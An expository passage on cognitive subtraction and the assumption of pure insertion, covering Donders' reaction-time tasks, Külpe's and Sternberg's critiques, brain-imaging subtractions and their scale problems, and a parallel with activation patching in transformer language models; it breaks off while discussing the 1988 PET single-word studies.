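# Cognitive subtraction and the assumption of pure insertion

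## What subtracting one task from another assumes

Cognitive subtraction is a method for measuring a mental process that never happens on its own. Researchers give people two tasks, only one of which needs the process. They take the same measurement during both tasks and attribute the difference to the process. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used the method in 1868 to estimate how long mental operations last. Brain-imaging researchers adopted it in the late 1980s to find out which parts of the brain carry out which operations. People who study the inner workings of language models now compare a model's responses to two prompts in much the same way.

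A commuter's drive home takes 30 minutes on most days and 42 minutes when she stops for bread. Subtracting gives 12 minutes for the stop, which is right only if the rest of the drive takes its usual time. If she hurries on bread days and saves 5 minutes on the road, the stop takes 17 minutes, but the subtraction still gives 12. She could check by timing the stop itself. Psychologists can't time a mental process directly, so they subtract one task from another, and the accuracy of the result depends on what they assume about the rest of the task.

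The drive without the stop is the baseline task, whose measure the researcher subtracts. Pure insertion is the assumption that adding a process to a task leaves the task's other processes unchanged.

### From two reaction times to one process

In a hypothetical experiment, a person does two tasks. In the first, she sees a number and says it aloud. In the second, she sees a number, adds seven, and says the sum. She starts to speak after an average of 1.0 second in the first task and 1.2 seconds in the second, and a researcher concludes that adding seven takes 0.2 seconds.

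The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, sets out what the researcher has to believe to get that far. She needs a theory of which processes each task uses: here, that both tasks need reading and speaking and only the second needs adding. She needs pure insertion, so that reading and speaking last as long in the second task as in the first. And she needs additivity, the assumption that the contributions of separate processes sum in the quantity she measures. With *t*(old) for the time that reading and speaking take and *t*(new) for the time that adding takes, the argument runs:

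- baseline task: RT = *t*(old)
- task with adding: RT = *t*(old) + *t*(new)
- difference: *t*(new)

Any of these beliefs can be false while the others hold. If the person also checks her sum before she speaks, the theory of the task is incomplete, and the 0.2 seconds cover both adding and checking, even though reading and speaking went on as before. If she reads the digits more carefully because a mistake would now spoil the sum, pure insertion fails. Additivity fails when processes overlap in time. If someone listens to a half-hour radio programme during a half-hour drive, the drive takes no longer, so subtraction would put the programme's length at zero. For reaction times, additivity follows from Donders' hypothesis that each mental operation finishes before the next begins. Sternberg remarks that people who apply the subtraction method have often tested neither pure insertion nor the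 rule by which the parts combine, although tests may be available.

### What changes when the measure is brain activity

The two main imaging methods measure blood flow, blood oxygen or glucose uptake rather than the firing of nerve cells itself. In positron emission tomography (PET), the person receives a small dose of a radioactive tracer, for instance in water or in a form of glucose. The scanner detects radiation from the tracer, more of which gathers where blood flow or glucose uptake is higher. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no tracer, because haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without its oxygen. The quantity fMRI measures is called the BOLD signal, for "blood oxygen level dependent". *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2025)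 explains that after neurons fire, blood flow to the area increases, oxygenated haemoglobin rises and deoxygenated haemoglobin falls. The response peaks about 5 seconds after the neural activity begins. A typical whole-brain fMRI scan divides the brain into cubes about 3 millimetres across, called voxels, and takes a new image every two or three seconds.

Both methods track the brain's energy supply, so the researcher has to infer the neural activity, and the two can disagree. *Task-evoked deactivations* compared BOLD with PET measurements of glucose use and found that, during a task, glucose use rose in parts of the prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex where the BOLD signal stayed level or fell. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) give a related warning in the title of their paper, *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*.

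An imaging subtraction compares two brain images voxel by voxel. In the standard example that Jones and colleagues use, people look at pictures of faces in one condition and houses in the other. The pictures are matched for brightness, contrast and variety, and people move their eyes and press buttons in the same way in both conditions. A region that is more active for faces therefore presumably does something that is needed for faces but not for houses.

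The researcher still needs every assumption she made for reaction times. On Sternberg's account, she must also assume that each process has its own place in the brain, that these places are far enough apart for the scanner to separate them, and that the brain activity underlying the old processes keeps the same pattern when the new one is added. This last assumption is pure insertion applied to neurons and blood flow, and it can fail even when ordinary pure insertion holds. The person in the adding experiment might read the digits as fast as before but use more of her visual cortex because she is paying closer attention. Her reaction times would not change, but the subtraction would place part of "adding" in the visual cortex. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues mainly criticized this neural version of pure insertion in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996).

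How much could a small change in the old activity matter? Shulman and Rothman (2019), in *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, write out the usual model for a single voxel as a sum:

activity = resting activity + contribution of process 1 + contribution of process 2 + …

Shulman and Rothman note that the resting term is generally about ten times as large as the increments that researchers attribute to cognitive processes. The subtraction therefore takes a small difference between two large numbers, and if a new task changed the resting term by a tenth, the change would be as large as the effect the researcher was looking for. Shulman and Rothman doubt the whole scheme and would rather correlate total brain activity with behaviour, without assuming separate mental processes in between, but one can accept their point about the small difference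 without going that far.

A rise in the fMRI signal may not mean that a process was added. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, also use energy, and Sternberg points out that the signal might therefore rise when a process has dropped out. Even a result that fits the theory doesn't confirm that people do the task in separate steps. If the signal in a region rises when a task requires adding as well as reading and speaking, the person could be doing the three in separate steps or, equally well, doing the whole task by a single process that uses an extra region.

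### Four cells and an interaction

With only two tasks the researcher cannot check pure insertion, because she has one difference and nothing to compare it with. Two more tasks help. Let the person in the invented experiment sometimes also translate her answer into French before she says it. Adding is now one factor, with two levels (absent or present), and translating is another. An experiment that runs every combination of the levels of two or more factors has a factorial design, and this one has four cells. Write Y for the measured quantity, with the first subscript for adding and the second for translating, and let the average times, in tenths of a second, be these:

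| | No translating | Translating |
|---|---|---|
| No adding | Y00 = 10 | Y01 = 11 |
| Adding | Y10 = 12 | Y11 = 18 |

Without translation, adding costs 12 − 10 = 2. With translation it costs 18 − 11 = 7. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor differs according to the level of the other:

(Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00) = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 = 18 − 12 − 11 + 10 = 5

Translating likewise takes 1 tenth of a second without adding and 6 with it, again a difference of 5. A laboratory that used only the left-hand column would publish 0.2 seconds as the time it takes to add seven. A laboratory whose participants were translating in both conditions would publish 0.7 seconds. Both would have subtracted correctly, but the time it takes to add seven depends on whether participants are also translating.

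When the interaction is zero, the table has the form that subtraction needs. Call the four tasks Task 0 (read and speak), Task 1 (read, add, speak), Task 2 (read, translate, speak) and Task 3 (read, add, translate, speak). Under pure insertion and additivity their times are

- RT0 = read + speak
- RT1 = read + add + speak
- RT2 = read + translate + speak
- RT3 = read + add + translate + speak

Subtract Task 2 from Task 3 and everything cancels except adding. Subtract Task 0 from Task 1 and the same thing is left. Hence

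RT3 − RT2 = RT1 − RT0

which says that the interaction is zero. Sternberg credits the equation to a 1966 paper by Taylor, who also tested it. For brain activity the same equation has to hold at every place in the brain. If A(*x*) is the activity at location *x*, then A3(*x*) − A2(*x*) = A1(*x*) − A0(*x*), and there are as many tests as there are locations. (With tens of thousands of voxels a few will fail by chance, so a researcher needs a statistical threshold here as she does anywhere else in imaging.)

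The two additions have to vary independently. Suppose a researcher has no Task 2, only a series of increasingly hard tasks, 0, 1 and 3. Michael Posner and Marcus Raichle, two pioneers of PET studies of cognition, suggested checking whether the steps add up to the total difference, that is, whether A3 − A0 equals (A1 − A0) + (A3 − A1). Sternberg replied that the two sides are always equal, whatever the brain is doing, because A1 cancels.

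The four-task equation can fail, so it is a real test, but it can also hold when pure insertion is false. Suppose that adding takes 150 milliseconds and also slows reading by 50, whether or not the person translates. Then RT1 − RT0 and RT3 − RT2 are both 200 milliseconds, so the equation holds, even though pure insertion is false and the estimate for adding is a third too high. The equation can expose a disturbance only if it depends on the other inserted process, because a disturbance that always accompanies adding can't be distinguished from the time adding itself takes.

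A further check helps with some of these cases. Printing the numbers faintly slows reading, and under pure insertion and additivity it should slow reading by the same amount in Task 0 and Task 1. Sternberg counts equal effects of this kind as support for pure insertion. The logic is again that of a four-cell table, with faint print in place of translation.

Real data are sometimes additive. Sternberg describes a 1995 experiment by Smulders and colleagues in which people responded to an intact or degraded digit with either one keystroke or a sequence of three. Degrading the digit added 35 milliseconds to reaction time, the longer response added 25, and the interaction was 2 milliseconds with a standard error of 5. This fits additivity well, though with that standard error a true interaction of 10 milliseconds would not be very surprising. The experiment also did not require the assumption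 of pure insertion, because its factors made existing processes harder and added no new ones.

### An interaction can come and go with the scale

Now take four other cells: Y00 = 10, Y10 = 20, Y01 = 20, Y11 = 40. The interaction is 40 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 10. But each factor simply doubles the measure, with or without the other. In logarithms a doubling is a constant step, and

log 40 − log 20 − log 20 + log 10 = log (40 × 10 / (20 × 20)) = log 1 = 0

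The four measurements have not changed. In raw units the factors interact, and in logarithms they are additive.

Whether two effects add or interact can depend on the scale used to measure them. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a driving example from Geoffrey Loftus, who brought the problem to psychologists' attention in 1978. On a 100-kilometre drive, going from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Something similar may hold for reaction times. In the diffusion model, a widely used account of quick decisions, evidence builds up to a threshold at a rate that reflects its quality, and mean reaction time is a curved function of that rate. A slowing from 300 to 350 milliseconds then reflects a much larger change in the rate than a slowing from 600 to 650.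 So if degrading the words on the screen slows old and young people alike by 50 milliseconds, the effects of age and degradation add in reaction time but interact in the rate, which is probably what the experimenter cares about.

Loftus's rule is that an interaction survives every order-preserving change of scale only if it crosses over. The interaction in the invented table for adding and translating does not cross over. Relabeling the values 10, 11, 12 and 18 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps their order and removes the interaction, because adding now raises the value by 2 in both columns. For a crossover, adding would have to slow people down when they do not translate and speed them up when they do, and no order-preserving change of scale can make a rise and a fall equal.

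Sternberg argues that a researcher can't choose a scale just because it makes her factors additive. She needs a plausible mechanism by which the parts would sum on that scale. Reaction time is a reasonable scale because the durations of successive steps sum to the total duration, but he can think of no mechanism by which two processes would each add a share to the square root of reaction time. With some mechanisms, the parts multiply instead. If a person has two independent ways to remember a word, the chance that both fail is the product of the separate chances of failure. The psychologist Larry Jacoby used this rule to build a method for separating conscious from unconscious memory, which uses division at the step where Donders would have subtracted.

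A researcher can use almost any sensible scale to show that a region is more active in one task than in the other. The choice of scale matters more if she wants to say how large the increase is, or that it is the same with and without a second process, because the answers to those questions depend on the scale.

### What a failed test leaves open

The researcher tested the theory of the tasks, pure insertion and additivity together, so if the four-task equation fails, the failure does not show which of them is wrong. In the invented table, the excess of 5 could mean that translating slows down the adding. It could also mean that the combined task needs a process that neither simpler task needs, such as holding the sum in mind while searching for the French word. Or each process might do exactly what it did before, but their contributions do not sum on this measure.

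There is evidence from imaging for the third possibility. Bao, Purington and Tjan (2015), in *Using an achiasmic human visual system*, studied a 24-year-old man born without an optic chiasm, where nerve fibres from the two eyes normally cross. Both halves of his visual field map onto the same patches of visual cortex, so a single voxel holds two populations of neurons, one for each half. The two populations share a blood supply but seem not to interact. A flickering pattern on one side did not make it harder for him to detect a faint target at the mirror-image spot on the other, and adapting one population to a stimulus did not adapt the other. The experimenters could therefore double the neural activity in a voxel by showing the same picture on both sides.

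The BOLD response to both pictures together was reliably smaller than the sum of the responses to each alone. Over the whole series of measurements, it grew roughly as the square root of the neural activity, so doubling the activity multiplied the signal by about 1.4. In a four-cell table, with a response of 0 to no picture and 1 to a picture on either side alone, the interaction is 1.4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.6. The four-task test fails here even though nothing in the neurons interacts and this is about as clean an example of pure insertion as biology is likely to provide.

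The evidence is limited to one man with a very rare condition, and to his early visual areas. However, Bao and colleagues found that the same curve reconciled twelve other fMRI studies with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. If the curve holds more widely, interactions in which the combined response is less than the sum of the separate responses are suspect, because a signal that flattens out as activity grows will produce this shortfall even when the two processes are independent. Flattening cannot produce a combined response greater than the sum, so a result like the one in the adding and translating table would need another explanation.

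*Interactive Effects of Three Core Goal Pursuit Processes on Brain Control Systems* describes an fMRI experiment that combined three demands: keeping a goal in mind, monitoring one's performance, and holding back a response. The demands interacted in some of the regions they engaged, and the paper suggests that pure insertion failed as a result. That may well be right, but where the combined response was smaller than the sum of the separate responses, the blood supply could also explain the shortfall, and the interaction alone cannot rule this out.

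### The same arithmetic in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and computes how likely every possible token is to come next. For each token in the prompt, it holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer of the network in turn computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in.

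Attention heads do part of that work by moving information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and every earlier one, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the token's residual stream. The feed-forward block, the layer's other main part, works on one token at a time. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that part of the network computes for a particular prompt, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed by training. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

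A researcher can also use subtraction to study a language model, by running it on two prompts that differ in one respect and comparing the activations or logits. She can then copy an activation from one run into the other, which a brain scanner can't do. This technique is called activation patching. Models also avoid several problems of brain imaging, because she can read every activation directly instead of inferring activity from blood flow, and a second run on the same prompt gives essentially the same numbers.

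A transformer has one kind of additivity built in, because each attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to the residual stream, but this does not guarantee pure insertion. An early head's output becomes part of the input to every later layer, which may then compute something different. The head's own contribution is still a separate term in the sum, but its presence can change the terms that later layers add.

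Whether two changes interact also depends on whether their effects are measured in logits or probabilities. The network converts logits to probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over all tokens. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and adding a fixed amount to that difference multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor. Suppose there are only two tokens, a right one and a wrong one, and the right one starts 4 logits behind. Each of two changes to the prompt closes the gap by 2, whether or not the other is made. The right token's logit minus the wrong one's is then −4 with neither change, −2 with either one and 0 with both, so there is no interaction in logits. The corresponding probabilities of the right token are about 2, 12 and 50 per cent, so either change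 adds 10 percentage points alone and 38 on top of the other.

An interaction can even change sign when the outcome is measured on a different scale. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a company whose mentoring programme makes employees less likely to quit. Mentoring cuts the chance of quitting from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among people who work from home, and from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among people on site. The reduction in percentage points is about four times as large for the on-site staff. In logits (here, the logarithm of the odds of quitting), the reduction is larger for those at home, at 1.46 against 0.59. Similarly, a researcher who asks whether two parts of a transformer strengthen or weaken each other's effect can get opposite answers from the same runs, depending on whether she uses logits or probabilities.

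## Donders' reaction-time tasks and the first objections

The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz used subtraction to measure the speed of nerve signals before Donders used it to time mental processes. In 1850 Helmholtz stimulated a frog's nerve at two points, one where it enters the muscle and one farther away, and measured how long the muscle took to contract each time. The difference between the two times was how long the signal took to travel between the points, which implied a speed of no more than 100 feet a second.

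To measure the speed of nerve conduction in people, Helmholtz stimulated the skin at two points, one closer to the brain than the other, and asked for a hand movement as quickly as possible. He attributed the difference in reaction time to the extra length of nerve, which gave a speed of about 200 feet a second. In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The Speed of Mental Processes", 1868), Donders objected that this works only if the brain's part of the reaction takes the same time wherever the skin is stimulated, which he thought unlikely. Baxt later stimulated the nerve to the thumb muscles at the wrist and above the elbow, so that the muscles twitched without the brain taking part. He found a speed of 33 metres a second, or about 108 feet, so Helmholtz's estimate had been too high by a factor of nearly two. Some of that error may have come from stimulating the two patches of skin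 with unequal strength.

Critics would later raise much the same objection to Donders' own experiments. A simple reaction to a sound or a light takes around a fifth of a second and includes a great deal besides thinking. Donders listed twelve steps, from the effect on the sense organ to the contraction of the muscle. By subtracting an estimate of the time spent in the nerves, he could conclude that forming an idea and deciding to act took less than a tenth of a second, but not that they took any time at all. So he left the twelve steps as they were, inserted a further mental step, and measured how much longer the reaction became.

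### The a, b and c tasks

In the first version, Donders and his student de Jaager attached electrodes to both of a person's feet. In one condition, the person knew which foot would receive a shock and signalled with the hand on that side. In the other, the person did not know which foot it would be and had to respond with the hand on the side of the shock. Not knowing added 66 milliseconds to the reaction time, after a correction for the left hand, which was 9 milliseconds slower than the right. Donders took this as the time needed to tell which side the shock was on and to direct the will to the matching hand. He wrote that the process was otherwise the same in both cases, which is the assumption of pure insertion, but he offered no test of it.

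When Donders replaced the shocks with lights, red for the right hand and white for the left, the same kind of decision took five people 154 milliseconds on average. He was the slowest, at 184 milliseconds, and remarked that he was twice as old as the others. He attributed the gap between shocks and lights to habit, since people are already inclined to answer a touch on the right with the right hand. When he asked them to use the opposite hand, they were slower and often mixed the hands up.

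He then turned to speech, which allowed him to split the added time in two. Two people sat in front of a phonautograph, a device that traces the vibrations of sound on a turning cylinder. One called out a syllable such as "ki" and the other repeated it as fast as possible. A tuning fork drew 261 waves a second on the same cylinder, so Donders could find the reaction time by counting waves. He ran three tasks:

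| Task | What the person hears | What the person does | Mean time (ms) | Fastest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A syllable known in advance | Repeats it | 201 | 170.5 |
| b | Any of several syllables | Repeats whichever it is | 284 | 237.5 |
| c | Any of several syllables | Repeats one agreed syllable and ignores the rest | 237 | 212.6 |

In the a task, the person only has to notice that something has happened and release a response she has ready. The c task was supposed to add discrimination, since she has to recognise the agreed syllable, and the b task was supposed to add the choice of a response as well. With the mean times, the two subtractions are

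- discrimination: c − a = 237 − 201 = 36 ms
- choice: b − c = 284 − 237 = 47 ms

Donders also subtracted the fastest times, which he considered the purest because distraction always lengthens a reaction. But he did not want to rely on them alone, because someone who is too tense may respond before the stimulus has had any effect. The fastest times give 42 milliseconds for discrimination and 25 for choice. He averaged these with the figures from the mean times and got 39 milliseconds for discrimination and 36 for choice. Recognising a syllable therefore seemed to take slightly longer than choosing what to say, although the mean times alone would have given the opposite result.

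The figures come from 38 reactions, all made by Donders in a single evening while a Mr Hamer called out the syllables. He recorded them on three rolls of paper, and his averages for each roll give discrimination times of 16, 42 and 45 milliseconds. The last roll has only four reaction times for the c task, three between 226 and 238 milliseconds and one of 274. Without the slow one, that roll's estimate drops from 45 to 35. The time for discrimination and choice together varied less, at 70, 90 and 87 milliseconds. The 39-millisecond figure is therefore a rough estimate for one person, even if every assumption behind the subtraction is correct.

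Donders relied on himself as a subject because many people found the c task hard and spoke when they should have kept quiet. He threw out a whole series of trials after one such mistake, because he could no longer be sure that the person had waited to recognise the syllable on the others.

### Whether the c task contains a choice

Donders held that the c task requires no choice of response, because the person keeps her mouth in position for "ki" and only has to breathe out when she hears it. But she also has to hold her breath back when she hears "ku", which she never has to do in the a task, and the slips suggest that this is not easy. If deciding whether to speak takes time, then c − a includes that time and is too long as a measure of discrimination. b − c is too short as a measure of choice, because it includes only the extra time needed to choose among syllables rather than choose whether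 to speak. Their sum, b − a, is unaffected.

Wilhelm Wundt, who did much to make psychology an experimental science, tried to remove the choice between moving and not moving with a fourth task, the d task. People made the same movement to every stimulus, but only once they had recognised it. The experimenter had to take their word that they had waited. Oswald Külpe, a former student of Wundt's, noted in his textbook *Outlines of Psychology* (Külpe, 1901; first published in German in 1893) that people could do the c task in two ways. If they practised until the agreed stimulus set off the movement automatically, their times were shorter than in the d task. If they avoided forming this link and decided each time whether to move, their times were the longest of all.

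In the automatic version, people could even respond faster than in some simple reactions. If one of those simple reactions were the baseline task, subtraction would give recognition a negative duration.

Donders found a further difficulty with printed vowels. When people read a vowel aloud instead of repeating one they heard, the b task took about 170 milliseconds longer than the a task, twice the difference for sounds. Yet in the c task people recognised the agreed letter almost as quickly as the agreed sound. By subtraction, nearly all of the extra time for letters should therefore come from choosing a response, even though people were choosing among the same spoken vowels. Some of it may well come from there, since repeating a sound is more direct than turning a letter into one. Donders' other explanation was that recognition is slower in the b task than in the c task. In the c task a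 person can keep the awaited letter in mind and check what appears against it, whereas in the b task she has to avoid expecting any particular letter so that she is equally ready for all of them.

Donders' explanation is plausible, and he had seen in his work on stereoscopic vision how much an idea formed in advance helps people recognise shapes. But if he was right, discrimination takes longer in the b task than in the c task. The difference b − c then includes this extra time as well as the time needed to choose a response, so pure insertion fails, at least for letters.

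### Külpe's objection

Külpe's criticism of the method centred on preparation. He wrote that a subtraction is valid only if "the interpolation of the mental act constitutes the sole change" in the reaction, so that "preparation, sensory stimulation and movement are precisely identical" in the two tasks. He then argued, task by task, that they were not identical.

He drew partly on introspection, in which trained observers reported what they experienced during an experiment. These psychologists had found that people could perform even the simplest reaction in two ways. In a "sensorial" reaction, the person concentrates on the stimulus she expects, and in a "muscular" reaction, on the movement she is about to make. Muscular reactions were faster, but people sometimes moved before the stimulus came or in response to the wrong one, often without realising it. Donders had also seen that someone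 waiting tensely for a flash of light will react to a sound or a knock. There was therefore more than one version of the *a* task to subtract, and the estimate depended on which one the observer had performed.

Recognition, in Külpe's account, added 30 to 50 milliseconds to a sensorial reaction. But in the simple task the observer waits for one definite sound, whereas in the recognition task she knows only the range from which it will come. Part of the added time may come from this poorer preparation. Külpe wrote of separating that part from the time for recognition that "there is no way of obtaining an answer". In the notation used earlier, where *t*(old) is the time the original processes take, the subtraction gives

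difference = *t*(new) + change in *t*(old)

and a single difference cannot determine two unknowns. Külpe suspected that for practised observers most of it was the second term, because merely shifting attention from the movement to the stimulus lengthened a simple reaction by even more.

This problem is hard to avoid through experimental design. An experimenter can often equalise preparation by mixing two kinds of trial in a random order, so that participants don't know which is coming. This doesn't work for the a task, where participants can skip discrimination only because they know the syllable in advance. That knowledge also helps them prepare, so the experimenter cannot remove the need to discriminate without improving preparation.

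Külpe also doubted that there was always a new process to time. An observer who gives a sensorial reaction already perceives the stimulus clearly, so Külpe could not see what a separate act of recognition would add. In his own case he noticed only "a slower apprehension of the sense impression", which would mean that an existing process had slowed without a new one being added. Choosing between two movements took 60 to 80 milliseconds longer than recognition, and choosing among ten took 300 or 400 milliseconds longer. But he argued that with enough practice a person no longer chooses at all. When a trained musician sees a note, her fingers move to it without deliberation. An experimenter who tests people before and after weeks of practice may therefore be timing different acts under the same name.

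The introspective evidence is weak, since nobody else could check what an observer reported, and Külpe's claim about his own recognition reactions describes only one person. The argument about preparation doesn't depend on introspection, because people know which task they are about to do and can prepare for it. But Külpe did not show how large the effect is. If preparation accounted for 5 of the 39 milliseconds, Donders' figure would still be a fair estimate of discrimination time, but if it accounted for 35, almost nothing would be left to call discrimination.

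Külpe wanted psychologists to keep measuring reaction times, but to compare how different conditions lengthen a reaction and put "no weight upon the absolute duration" of recognition or choice. In the 1920s behaviourists, who held that psychology should study observable behaviour, drew the field away from inner mental events, and interest in timing them declined. It revived in the 1960s. Researchers met in Eindhoven in 1968 to mark the centenary of Donders' paper, and an English translation appeared in the *Proceedings of the Donders centenary symposium on reaction time* (1969). In the same volume, Saul Sternberg proposed a way to look for successive mental processes without adding or removing any.

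### Sternberg's additive-factor method

In the additive-factor method, people do the same task throughout. The experimenter uses a factorial design, with two factors that make parts of the task easier or harder. Suppose the task consists of two successive stages, A and B, that factor F changes only how long A takes, and that factor G changes only how long B takes. Then

RT(F, G) = *a*(F) + *b*(G)

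where *a* and *b* are the durations of the two stages. Changing F from level 1 to level 2 lengthens the reaction by *a*(F2) − *a*(F1). The term for G cancels, so the effect of F is the same at both levels of G and the interaction is zero. The experimenter reasons in the other direction. If two factors have additive effects, she infers that they act on different stages. If they interact, she infers that they probably act on at least one stage in common.

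In Sternberg's best-known experiments, a person memorised a short list of digits, then saw a single digit and pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it had not. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the reaction time, as if the person compared the displayed digit with the memorised ones one at a time. Sternberg then made the displayed digit harder to read by covering it with a checkerboard pattern. Once people had some practice, the pattern slowed them by about the same amount whether they had memorised one digit or four.

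The additive result suggests that people first turn the digit they see into some internal form and then compare that form with the list. If they had compared the blurred image itself, and the blur had slowed each comparison by 10 milliseconds, it would have added 10 milliseconds to the reaction time with one digit in memory and 40 with four. Sternberg added further factors, such as whether the correct answer was yes or no and how often each answer was needed, and arrived at four stages: reading the digit, comparing it with the list, deciding on the answer, and preparing the response.

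Sternberg's method keeps Donders' assumption that reaction time is the sum of the durations of successive processes. It drops pure insertion, because every combination of factor levels uses the same processes. It instead assumes what Sternberg calls selective influence, meaning that each factor changes its own stage without changing the other. He points out that an additive result supports selective influence and the summing of durations jointly.

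The experimenter learns less this way, because she finds out how much a blurred digit lengthens the first stage but not how long that stage lasts with a clear one. If she takes the 38 milliseconds as the duration of one comparison, she assumes that a longer list adds a comparison and leaves the rest of the task unchanged, which is pure insertion on a smaller scale. An additive result also does not prove that the stages are strictly successive. In 1979 James McClelland showed that factors can have nearly additive effects in a model where each process passes on partial results before it has finished.

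Research on sleep loss shows that conclusions can depend on whether experimenters compare tasks or vary factors within one. Sternberg describes work by Sanders and colleagues (1982), who combined sleep loss with other factors in a single task. Their results suggest that sleep loss slows the identification of a stimulus but not the selection of a response. Humphrey, Kramer and Stanny (1994) used an electrical brain response called the P300 to divide reaction time into an early and a late part, and their data also suggest that sleep loss affects perception. Dinges and Kribbs (1991), who compared performance across a wide range of tasks, concluded instead that sleepiness affects all cognitive functioning. Sternberg suggests that this may be because every task involves some perception. If so, a purely perceptual impairment would affect every task, and comparing tasks could not show that the impairment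 was perceptual.

### Tests of pure insertion

Sternberg's method lets researchers avoid assuming pure insertion, but it does not test whether the assumption is false. Donders' three tasks can't test it either, because his two differences add up to b − a whether or not the assumption holds. To test the four-task equation, as Taylor did in 1966, Donders would have needed a task with a choice of response but no discrimination. Such a task is awkward to devise, because participants have to tell the signals apart to know which response to make.

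An experimenter can also test the assumption by adding a factor to Donders' own tasks. By Sternberg's reasoning, a factor that affects only an inserted process should have no effect in the baseline task, and one that affects only the old processes should have the same effect in both tasks. For instance, if making all the syllables quieter only delayed the moment when the person noticed a sound, all three of Donders' tasks should take longer by the same amount. A larger delay in the b task would count against pure insertion, unless the quieter sound also made the syllables harder to tell apart.

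Later tests gave conflicting answers. Gottsdanker and Shragg reported evidence in favour of Donders' method in 1985, but Ilan and Miller reported a violation of pure insertion in 1994 when the added process was mental rotation. In a typical rotation task, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. They take longer the further the letter is from upright, apparently because they first turn it upright mentally. The obvious baseline task uses letters that are already upright. Subtraction then assumes that people judge a letter they have just turned as quickly as one they never had to turn.

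Pure insertion can also fail in ways that reaction times do not reveal. For example, a person might press a key harder in one task than in another but take the same time to do it. Ulrich, Mattes and Miller therefore measured the force of people's responses when they examined Donders' assumption in 1999. Such a difference in force would not affect an estimate of how long a process lasts, but it would contradict the claim that the old processes carry on exactly as before.

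The supporting and contrary results can both be correct, because pure insertion is a separate claim about each pair of tasks. Adding one process to a task may leave the other processes unchanged even if adding a different one does not. Evidence that subtraction works for a choice between two keys is therefore weak evidence that it works for mental rotation, and its failure for mental rotation does not refute Donders' figure for syllables.

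Results that support pure insertion also need to come from large experiments. On the roll of paper that Donders printed in full, the five reaction times in task a range from 172 to 230 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 24. If reaction times in all four tasks of a test varied that much, an experimenter would need roughly 100 reactions per task to reduce the standard error of the interaction to 5 milliseconds. She would still miss a true interaction of 10 milliseconds, a quarter of the time Donders measured for discrimination, in about half of such experiments.

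An error of 20 milliseconds would be half of Donders' discrimination time, but it matters much less for a slower process. Mentally turning a letter upside down can take several hundred milliseconds, so a researcher who misjudged the baseline by 20 would still have a useful estimate. Külpe's objection is therefore most serious for the brief processes that Donders set out to measure.

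## The PET studies of single words

In the 1980s, a group at Washington University in St Louis applied Donders' design to brain imaging. For *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing* (1988), Petersen, Fox, Posner and colleagues scanned people during four tasks, each meant to add one kind of mental operation to the task before it. They cited Sternberg's 1969 paper on the additive-factor method, but their design inserted new processes, which that method avoids.

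The researchers wanted to know how the brain handles a single word. According to an older account, which the neurologist Norman Geschwind had done much to revive, the brain processes a printed word in a fixed series of areas and must turn it into sound before the reader can understand or say it. Newer psychological models allowed several routes from print to speech and meaning. If each operation had its own place in the brain, a scanner might show which operations reading involved and which a reader could skip.

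### Four tasks and three subtractions

The tracer was water containing radioactive oxygen with a half-life of about two minutes. A scan took about 40 seconds, and the radioactivity was nearly gone about ten minutes later, so the same person could do several tasks in one session. The person repeated a single task throughout each scan because PET produced only one image per scan.

In the simplest task, the person looked at a small mark on a screen. In the second, nouns also appeared on the screen or came through earphones, and the person did not respond to them. In the third, she said each noun aloud. In the fourth, she said a verb that went with the noun. Gabrieli, Poldrack and Desmond give the example of "eat" for "cake" in *The role of left prefrontal cortex in language and memory*.

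For each person, the researchers subtracted each task's image from the image for the next task up. They then fitted the difference images to a standard map of the brain and averaged them across people. Averaging brings out changes that people share, but it also blurs them because brains differ in shape.

| Subtraction | Where blood flow rose | Process credited |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing or hearing nouns − looking at the mark | Printed nouns: visual areas at the back of the brain. Spoken nouns: auditory cortex on both sides and an area where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet | Taking in the word's visual form or its sound |
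| Saying nouns − seeing or hearing them | Areas that control and sense the mouth, and premotor areas | Planning and producing speech |
| Saying verbs − saying nouns | Left inferior prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, right side of the cerebellum | Linking words by meaning (prefrontal), attention (cingulate) |

*Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words* (Petersen, Fox and colleagues, 1989) gave a fuller account and described the last group more cautiously, as areas active in tasks with "semantic or attentional demands". Other statements by the researchers went further. Lloyd, in *Terra Cognita*, quotes the 1988 conclusion that the results showed "localization of different codes in widely separated areas of the cerebral cortex". *Localization of cognitive operations in the human brain* (1988), a companion paper in *Science*, used the word-reading results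 to support the general hypothesis that the brain localises the elementary operations proposed by cognitive theories, and that a task such as reading combines them.

### What else changed at each step

The first subtraction compares words with almost nothing, so the result includes whatever the brain does with any changing picture or complicated sound. *The Neural Substrate for Concrete, Abstract, and Emotional Word Lexica*, a later PET study of ten people, lists anticipation, emotional responses, visual analysis and the recognition of spelling among the processes that occur together when someone merely looks at words. The study used random letter strings for comparison.

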